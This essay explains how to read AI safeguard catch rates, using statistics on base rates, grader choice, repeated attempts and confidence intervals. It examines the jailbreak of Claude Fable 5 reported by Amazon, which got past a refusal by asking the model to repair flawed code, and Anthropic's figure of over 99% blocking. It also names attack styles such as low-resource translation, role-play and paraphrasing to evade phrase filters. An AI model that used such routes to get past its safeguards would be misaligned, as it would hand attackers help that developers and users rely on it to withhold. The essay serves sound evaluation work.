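# What Per-Technique Catch Rates Do and Do Not Say About Safeguard Strength

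## What a catch rate measures

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a deployed AI system from giving harmful help or following a hijacker's instructions. Some are trained into the model, which learns to refuse certain requests, and others are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, used by people who want forbidden help. AI agents that read web pages and emails for a user also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material to make the agent act against the user.

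Developers and outside testers usually test a safeguard by attacking it and calculating its catch rate, the share of attack attempts that it blocks. The rate often covers a single technique, a named method of attack whose scope the tester defines. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new safeguard on the model Claude Fable 5 blocks one such technique in over 99% of cases. The value of such a figure depends on where in the system the safeguard blocks attacks and which attempts the tester counted.

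### The path of a request

A request to a deployed model usually goes first to an input classifier. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests, outputs or a model's internal activity and flags any that appear harmful. If the input classifier doesn't flag the request, the main model receives it and may still refuse. If the model answers, an output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off. The developer can later search its records for patterns of misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats trained refusals as the first line of defence and describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. Anthropic also uses access controls for Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude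 Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

Real systems depart from this layout. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To reduce computation, it then put a lightweight classifier in front of all traffic and sent suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a slower, more accurate one. A flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange on for a closer look, so a tester who counted those flags as catches would overstate what the system blocks. Other scores could understate it. OpenAI runs some of its published safety evaluations for GPT-5.6 on the model without its system-level safeguards, so those scores leave out whatever the outer layers would have stopped. Developers therefore have to state whether a catch rate describes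 one layer or the whole chain.

### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Suppose a safeguard handles 10,000 requests and 200 of them are attacks. The numbers here are invented.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Harmless requests | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is 198 out of 200, or 99%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, is 98 out of 9,800, or 1%. The base rate, the share of all real requests that are malicious, is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Precision, the share of blocked requests that are malicious, is 198 out of 296, or about 67%. So about a third of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the safeguard misjudges only 1% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Precision drops further as attacks become rarer.

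The catch rate is calculated from the top row alone, so a safeguard that blocked everything would score 100%. Most attack tests have no bottom row, or have one filled with however many harmless prompts the tester had. The base rate and the precision therefore have to come from real traffic, where nobody knows for certain which requests belong in which row.

Even a tester with full knowledge would have to decide where harm begins. Much security work is useful to both attackers and defenders, and Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. In the "low-risk dual use" category, which includes finding software flaws that other tools can already find, the company expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction as a margin of safety. One tester could score such a block as a catch and another as a false positive.

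### Getting past a filter is only a step

The two attacks in the "Allowed" column have got past the safeguard but have not yet succeeded. The model behind the filter may refuse, misread a garbled request, or answer too vaguely to be useful, or a later classifier may stop the output. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacker goals, that end in harmful output or action, so it is not simply one minus the catch rate.

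Jailbreaks often make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, once plainly and once under each of two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the output. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker who got through with either would have received noticeably worse help, though the difference between the two suggests that attacks that reduce accuracy less may exist.

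A catch rate also depends on the grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The choice of grader can reverse a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One attack translated the requests into languages that are scarce in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) when the grader also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 answers the team examined from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

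Which grader is stricter can depend on the attack. The automated grader that had been so strict with the translations gave an attack using fictional scenarios a score of 37.3%, while a second one in the same study gave it zero. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of the problem by scoring whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable separately from whether it gives usable help, since a response can condemn an act and then explain how to do it.

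There is also the matter of what goes in the denominator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that attack success rates normally count goals, such as obtaining one particular piece of forbidden advice, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. In one published comparison that they took apart, a method with 89% success had the best of 392 responses to work with for each goal. Its rival, at 31%, had one. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

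1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each try has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker who makes 90 tries has about a 60% chance of getting past it at least once. Real tries are rarely independent and some goals are harder than others, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. Still, a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts may let most persistent attackers get something past it at least once. Whether they then reach their goal depends on everything behind the safeguard.

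### An average over techniques

A safeguard has a separate catch rate for every technique, and an overall figure is a weighted average of them:

C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here cᵢ is the catch rate on technique i, and wᵢ is the share of test attempts that use it. The tester sets these weights, often without realizing it, by deciding how many attempts to run with each technique.

Suppose a test uses ten techniques in equal shares, and the safeguard catches nine of them 99% of the time and the tenth 40% of the time. The average catch rate is (9 × 99 + 40) / 10, or 93.1%. An attacker who knows about the weak technique has no reason to use the other nine, and so gets past 60% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the test as a whole. The average also changes with the mix of techniques, even when the safeguard stays the same. It is 98.4% if the weak technique makes up 1% of the test and 69.5% if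 it makes up half, though the attacker gets past 60% of the time in either case.

The MLCommons benchmark shows the same pattern in real data. Maple and colleagues ran eleven attacks against eight open-weight models, which gave unsafe responses 18.65% of the time overall, compared with 11.08% for the same requests asked plainly. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording were between 12.0% and 14.9%. These rates measure harmful output, so subtracting them from 100% does not give catch rates, but averaging works the same way for both. An attacker who picks role-play succeeds about twice as often as the overall rate suggests. The 35.7% is also an average over eight models that behaved very differently, three of which gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without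 it.

Most techniques have several possible settings, and a catch rate for a technique may describe only one of them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the success of the best single setting with the coverage an attacker gets from all the tested settings together. The gap ranged from 18 to 33 percentage points across two families of attack and three models.

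*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is difficult to find the right weights for an average catch rate. Earlier research on fooling image classifiers mostly allowed the attacker to alter each pixel by a small fixed amount, which defined the set of possible attacks. With language models, any input may be an attack, so there is no complete list from which to draw a fair sample. An average over a fixed list is still good for comparing two versions of a safeguard. If the weights come from logs of real attacks, the average also estimates the share of current attacks that the safeguard stops, as long as attackers keep doing what they do now.

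### Sampling error

Suppose there is only one technique, one setting and a grader who makes no mistakes. A tester blocks out 200 attempts, sees 198 of them caught and reports 99%. Another 200 attempts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. Testers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

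The formula most people learn, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. It gives 97.6% to 100.4%, and with 200 blocks in 200 attempts the range would shrink to nothing, as if the tester had proved perfection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests and found that such intervals miss the true value too often. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson's for yes-or-no results. With z = 1.96 it is

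[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 198 blocks in 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 96.4% to 99.7%. Attackers care about misses, and although this interval looks narrow, the true miss rate could plausibly be 0.3% or more than ten times that, at 3.6%.

When a tester sees no misses in n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no misses if the true miss rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. For a safeguard, 200 attempts without a miss put the upper bound at 1.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts without a miss.

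Those attempts have to be independent, and in jailbreak testing they often aren't. If the 200 attempts are 20 prompts, each reworded ten times, and all ten rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, the tester has only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 14%. Maple and colleagues have a milder version of this problem because they made their attack prompts by repeatedly transforming the same 24 starting prompts per type of harm. This is one of their reasons for not publishing results for individual models by type of harm.

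Both calculations describe only the population that the tester sampled. If all the attempts were in English and used one technique against one version of the system, the interval covers only attempts of that kind. It does not allow for a new technique, whose catch rate may be anything. The MLCommons figures include an error rate that did not hold beyond the sample it was measured on. When the team checked its automated grader against human labels, the grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses. If it had done so throughout the benchmark, the average unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, even if no model had produced anything harmful. The average was 18.65%, and since the grader was the same, the benchmark responses must have differed from those used in the check.

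A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to how the safeguard responds, so its sample includes no attackers who learn. The MLCommons benchmark is static because nobody revises a prompt after seeing it fail. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the safeguard. After a block, they may try a variant (a reworded, translated or restructured attack with the same method and goal), switch to another technique, or look for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. Static tests are cheap to run and repeatable, and they quickly show whether an update has broken something. But a safeguard can easily do well on them for the wrong reason. Rando and colleagues observe that developers often patch their models against the specific attack just reported, and that the original evaluations of several defences overestimated their strength.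 To learn what an adaptive attacker can do, a developer has to let people act as one. After their comparisons on a fixed set of jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues had human testers try to break the finished system.

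## The claim that Fable 5 blocks a reported technique over 99% of the time

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It made Fable 5 generally available, with safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing the dangerous part of those abilities.

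Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The finding quickly reached the White House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and President Trump approved restrictions soon after.

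On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the think tank Center for a New American Security.

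Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block what the Amazon researchers had described. The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day. In the post announcing its return, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 now blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases.

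### What the sentence covers

An outsider can't know what Fable 5 blocks without knowing what the technique is, and Amazon's report doesn't appear to be public. The fullest account of it comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who received a copy from Anthropic. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with catalogued vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

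"The technique" could mean the exact prompts in the report applied to the same code, any request to repair code that ends up revealing its weaknesses, or any route to the same result. Anthropic says the new classifier targets "the behavior described in the report", which suggests something fairly broad, but it gives its figure only for the specific technique. A classifier trained on the behaviour may well catch requests that Amazon never tried. Anthropic doesn't say whether its test included any variants, so the 99% figure doesn't show whether it does. The figure also doesn't cover other people's findings from the same days. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken the model, and CNAS refers to several other companies.

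A "case" is just as open. It might be one request, one conversation, one file of code, or one run through the whole procedure. Suppose the procedure takes three requests, the classifier catches each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others, and a single block ends the attempt. It then interrupts

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

of complete runs, even though it misses one request in five. If Anthropic counted single requests instead, a 99% rate per request would mean that almost no run of three gets through without a block. The same published sentence fits both safeguards, and one of them is far weaker.

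When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 takes it over. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5 had for Amazon. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request, a user whom Fable 5 has blocked may still get the same information. Anthropic doesn't say how Opus 4.8 responded to the requests in the test. The handover makes sense if the aim is to keep Fable 5's extra abilities away from attackers. But the 99% is then the share of cases in which Fable 5 didn't answer, which may be quite different from the share in which the user didn't get the information.

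Anthropic adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. This seems to describe the cases that the classifier missed. If so, no attack in the test succeeded, which is a stronger result than the 99% block rate. That result would depend entirely on whoever judged the level of detail, and Anthropic names neither the grader nor the standard. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues showed how much such judgments can change when the grader changes.

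The number of cases tested is also missing. Blocking 199 of 200 cases would justify "over 99%", but Wilson's 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 97.2% to 99.9%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be nearly 3%. Blocking 19,900 of 20,000 cases would also justify "over 99%", with an interval of 99.4% to 99.6%.

Finally, Anthropic gives no score for the old classifier on the same cases. The old classifier must have let some of them through, or there would have been no report. If it already stopped 90%, the new classifier cut the misses at least tenfold, and if it stopped none, at least a hundredfold. Anthropic does say that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often. The published posts therefore show which layer does the blocking, what the user sees afterwards, and that false positives rose, but not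 what Anthropic counted.

A developer has good reasons not to publish its test prompts, which could help attackers find the edges of a classifier. Publishing the number of cases or the old version's score would hardly help them, and Anthropic has since published another figure with more context. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. An outsider can learn more from this 78% than from the 99%, because the paper states what it is a share of and gives the false positive rate. However, the 78% leaves out any harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, and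 the method flags conversations for review rather than blocking them.

### What else Anthropic's case rests on

Anthropic gave the percentage alongside its main argument, which is that the Amazon researchers never got anything dangerous from Fable 5. When it tested less capable models, many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, so an attacker with access to any of them gained nothing from Fable 5.

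That is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. According to Moussouris, the researchers used vulnerabilities that were already catalogued or had been planted for the test. A test on such targets can show that the model cooperates, but not how much it could do if it cooperated on something hard. To find that out, someone would have to apply the technique to code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but that may be because the technique cannot expose them or because nobody asked for them. Anthropic reports no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

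The safety margin is meant to close this gap. Cybersecurity requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. If the classifier started blocking only where real danger begins, it would miss some dangerous requests through ordinary error. Anthropic instead starts blocking much earlier, among requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The probably harmless requests that it blocks make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

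Anthropic uses the margin to classify jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request, but doesn't reach the behaviour that the safeguards mainly exist to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only some specific part of that behaviour, which limits what an attacker can do with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks reported by then as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

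If that is the right group, the safeguards did roughly what they were designed to do, and the attack got partway through the margin without crossing it. In that case, the 99% is a catch rate for requests that Anthropic thinks are mostly harmless. It gives little information about what happens when somebody tries to get help with ransomware, which is at the harmful end of the range and which other layers of safeguards also cover.

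The grouping is also open to some doubt. Most of what the Amazon researchers asked for was probably benign or low-risk under Anthropic's own four categories of cybersecurity request. But Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report seems to fall under that heading, and it may also have been what worried people most. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, several people familiar with Amazon's concerns said that these centred on "proofs of concept", meaning code that shows that a flaw is real. Security teams routinely write such code to understand and fix flaws. Anthropic's categories alone therefore don't justify the label "minor" without the other argument, that every model tested could write the same code.

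Anthropic's remaining support is its report that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own statement, so the public has only Anthropic's version of the verdict, with no account of how long the testers worked, what they attempted or what they got past. The verdict still carries some weight, because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, and Anthropic would have been foolish to misreport its findings in the week the controls ended.

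CAISI's verdict doesn't specifically support the 99% figure, because it also covers the old safeguards, which had let Amazon's technique through. Evidently, CAISI can judge a system extraordinarily strong even if a simple request at the edge of what it blocks gets through. Some coverage blurred the difference between the verdict and the figure. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributed the 99% to Anthropic but placed the story under a subheading about "US-approved" safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* said that CAISI had "independently verified" the figure, although Anthropic had claimed only that CAISI tested the safeguards. Other testers' results are mixed. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours, according to CNAS, while Fable 5's safeguards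 held in the comparison of four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the testing organization FAR.AI.

### How outside experts read the finding

Moussouris doesn't accept that Amazon found a jailbreak. In her view, repairing flawed code, saying why a repair is needed and testing the result are ordinary defensive tasks, and Fable 5 did them when asked. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported her view a little differently, saying she thought the bypass was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk. Her view should be treated with some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she says the company isn't paying her, and she has criticized its response as sharply as the government's.

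If she is right about the requests, the 99% is a false positive rate for work that defenders do every day. Anthropic describes the technique similarly, saying that it "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether keeping attackers further from something worse justifies blocking such work.

In June Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. The second prediction has held up, at least in direction. After the relaunch, she pointed in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* to Anthropic's admission about routine coding and debugging, and noted that such requests now fall back to a weaker model. Whether the first prediction was right depends on what counts as a fix. Fable 5 does block the reported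 technique, if Anthropic's figure is right. But a defender and an attacker can send the same file with the same words, and no classifier that reads only the text can tell them apart. Anthropic says much the same about its high-risk category, where legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is asking and with what authorization. It expects to keep blocking those requests until it has better ways to restrict them to people it knows.

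Nearly 150 other security experts took her side, signing an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, that asked the administration to reverse the controls. CyberScoop reported their argument that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open models can reproduce the reported results. This agrees with Anthropic's tests but isn't quite a second confirmation, because most of the signatories had not seen the report, as Moussouris acknowledged at the time. The letter is good evidence of what people who use these models daily think the models can do. The sources on what Amazon found are Moussouris and Stamos, who told Axios after speaking with technical staff involved that the findings didn't appear to be unique to Anthropic's models.

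Fewer people have publicly defended the case for alarm. Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. That inference is sound, but it concerns only how easily someone can get past the safeguard, not what they could do afterward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue more carefully, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they target a high-risk field such as cyberattacks. CNAS, writing four days before the controls ended, treated the severity of the finding as unresolved and attributed this to the lack of any agreed way to assess it.

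### How much a miss matters

Everyone in this dispute could have accepted the same catch rate and still disagreed, because a catch rate counts every miss alike. A rough formula for the harm that a safeguard lets through is

H = N × (1 − c) × s

where N is the number of attempts, c the catch rate and s the average harm done by a miss. Most published test results concern c. The argument over Fable 5 was mainly about s.

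Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading how serious a jailbreak is. The company outlined the idea when it relaunched Fable 5, then published an early draft that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a number chosen here only for illustration, one miss at CJS-4 does as much harm as 125 misses at CJS-1. A safeguard that misses ten of 1,000 attempts at CJS-1, a 99% catch rate, would then allow far less harm than one that misses a single attempt in 1,000 at CJS-4, a 99.9% catch rate.

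A scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker must still supply the judgement to sort good results from bad.
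- *Breadth* is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can learn the technique in the first place. A public technique gets the full score.

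Anthropic separates two kinds of expertise that are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak might require a very skilled prompter yet provide only what a beginner could find online, or it might require little prompting skill and provide help that a beginner couldn't find.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the scorer may raise. Reasons to raise it include an output that is alarming in itself (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a finding that becomes worse in combination with others.

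Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw in the same way today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

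By this logic, the Amazon finding would get a CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Scoring would stop at the first axis, even though the finding would have scored quite well on others, particularly discoverability, since newspapers had printed the prompt in their headlines within a week.

The addition has a weakness too. A technique gets 0 for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, and also if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This confidentiality lowers the floor, even though it doesn't stop a well-funded attacker from finding the same technique independently. A developer could also lower its own scores by requiring outside testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. The scorer can correct for this by raising the level, but no rule requires them to.

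CNAS had proposed four axes of its own a few days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, and the two sets overlap considerably.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth, across cyber targets and tasks | Universality, across prompts and whole domains |
| How easily others can obtain or use it | Discoverability and ease of weaponization | Diffusion |
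| How long an interaction it works for | No separate axis | Depth, from one exchange to long agentic tasks |

Depth is the most useful addition. If a harm requires hours of work by an AI agent, a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer and then fails is a small problem, while one that holds for the whole task is serious. Anthropic's draft covers this only indirectly, in the point that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack. On CNAS's universality axis, a technique that unlocked help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons would also rate higher than one limited to cyberattacks, whereas the CJS scale covers only cyber tasks. Anthropic's draft is better worked out, with rules for combining the axes into a level, which CNAS doesn't attempt.

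### Severity compared with what, and judged by whom

Both proposals measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already get, and there is a strong case for doing so. Blocking help that anyone can find elsewhere does little to stop attackers and gets in the way of defenders, who far outnumber them in ordinary use. Without this baseline, a model that explained known bugs would look as dangerous as one that discovered new ones.

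But the baseline includes other companies' models. If five models can all write the same exploit, each developer can point to the other four and score a jailbreak of its own model at zero, even though the five together have put the exploit within everyone's reach. The developer with the weakest safeguards then sets the standard for the rest. The baseline also rises over time. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, and as they do, the score for a given jailbreak of Fable 5 will fall without anyone having fixed it. The lower score correctly measures what the jailbreak adds, but it doesn't show that the world is getting safer.

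The comparison can also go wrong in practice, because showing that a weaker model *can* find a vulnerability is much easier than showing that it finds it as often, as quickly and as cheaply. As SecurityBrief New Zealand summarizes the draft, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for an attack, so speed and cost belong in the score. Anthropic reports neither in its account of its tests on weaker models, and it doesn't report how many tries or how much help each model got. An attacker scanning thousands of programs would get far less from a model that succeeds once in fifty tries than from one that succeeds every time. These omissions probably matter little for the few flaws in the Amazon report, since all eight models reproduced the exploit, but a harder case would need success rates for every model compared.

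The other difficulty is that the developer does the scoring. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue that companies have a motive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. They also say that companies grade reports by unpublished standards, which differ so much that a top-severity finding at one "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they have a stake in the matter too. FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, says that these companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

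The rule that a score can only go up stops a company from explaining away an awkward total afterwards, but it doesn't constrain the scores the company enters in the first place. A developer that sincerely believes its model offers attackers nothing new will enter zero for capability gain, and the floor will be zero as well. Anthropic and the government disagreed on this question in June, and under the draft rules, Anthropic's answer to it would have settled the rating.

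Barton-Cooper and Gleave nonetheless support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work on it. They would add a public rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and an appeal to an independent expert when a reporter disputes a grade. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the case would appear in published statistics. In the longer run they want a third party to receive and grade reports for all developers, modelled on a coordination centre that has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each attack and its variants and test them on models from across the industry. Having someone other than the accused company run the comparison would address both developers' self-interest and the shortcomings in the evidence about weaker models.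 It would do less about political pressure, which Senator Mark Warner and other critics of the June order suspected had played a part.

Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic used as a model for the CJS. For years organizations decided what to patch first from the CVSS score alone, although it leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. A jailbreak score could fail in the same way, because none of the CJS axes covers where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters much more in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot.

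In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026), it grades jailbreaks by what they add to an attacker's capabilities, how much they cover and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely follow the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A common scale would make it harder for two companies to give the same jailbreak very different grades, but the Forum's members would still be writing the standard for judging their own failures.

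## Whether a block holds when the attack is reworded

If Anthropic's test of Fable 5 included no variants, its 99% figure doesn't show what the new classifier learned. Developers train classifiers on examples of attacks, and a classifier may learn the wording of those examples, their structure (such as a role-play frame around the request) or the harm they are meant to cause. A classifier that has learned only the wording may miss the same attack when a few words are replaced with synonyms. One that has learned the structure should still catch that attack, but it may miss the same request in a different frame and block harmless requests in the familiar one. One that has learned to recognise the harm should catch the attack after either change. All three can score close to 100% on a test made up of examples like those in the training data.

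*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The study's prompts came from shared templates. The detector was 100% accurate on a random tenth of the pool that supplied its training data. When it was trained with the same settings but without three types of attack, its accuracy was 75.5%.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for the cause of such gaps by training classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Most of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The main classifier for the model Llama-3.1-8B scored a random attack above a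 random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 91.2% of the time when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn and tested on that one. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier had also learned something about attacks. Across six datasets, the drop in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points, and a developer who tested only on familiar data would not have known where to expect the larger drops.

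### A filter that matches phrases

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested rewording directly. The attacks came from five of the ten categories in the security community OWASP's list of the most critical risks to applications built on language models. The safeguard was a simple filter, placed in front of a small dummy server that echoes prompts. It refuses any request matching one of eight patterns, mostly phrases from well-known jailbreaks.

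Maiorano sent 60 original attack templates through the filter, then 300 paraphrases, five of each original. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the intent, change the wording and avoid the original's trigger words. The table gives the share blocked, with 95% Wilson intervals. The p-values, from Fisher's exact test, are the probability of a difference at least this large if rewording had no effect.

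| Category | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 4 of 20: 20% (8–42%) | 5 of 100: 5% (2–11%) | 0.04 |
| Leaking the developer's hidden instructions | 2 of 8: 25% (7–59%) | 0 of 40: 0% (0–9%) | 0.02 |
| Disclosing sensitive information | 0 of 12: 0% (0–24%) | 0 of 60: 0% (0–6%) | 1.00 |
| Giving an agent too much power | 0 of 10: 0% (0–28%) | 0 of 50: 0% (0–7%) | 1.00 |
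| Running up computing costs | 0 of 10: 0% (0–28%) | 0 of 50: 0% (0–7%) | 1.00 |
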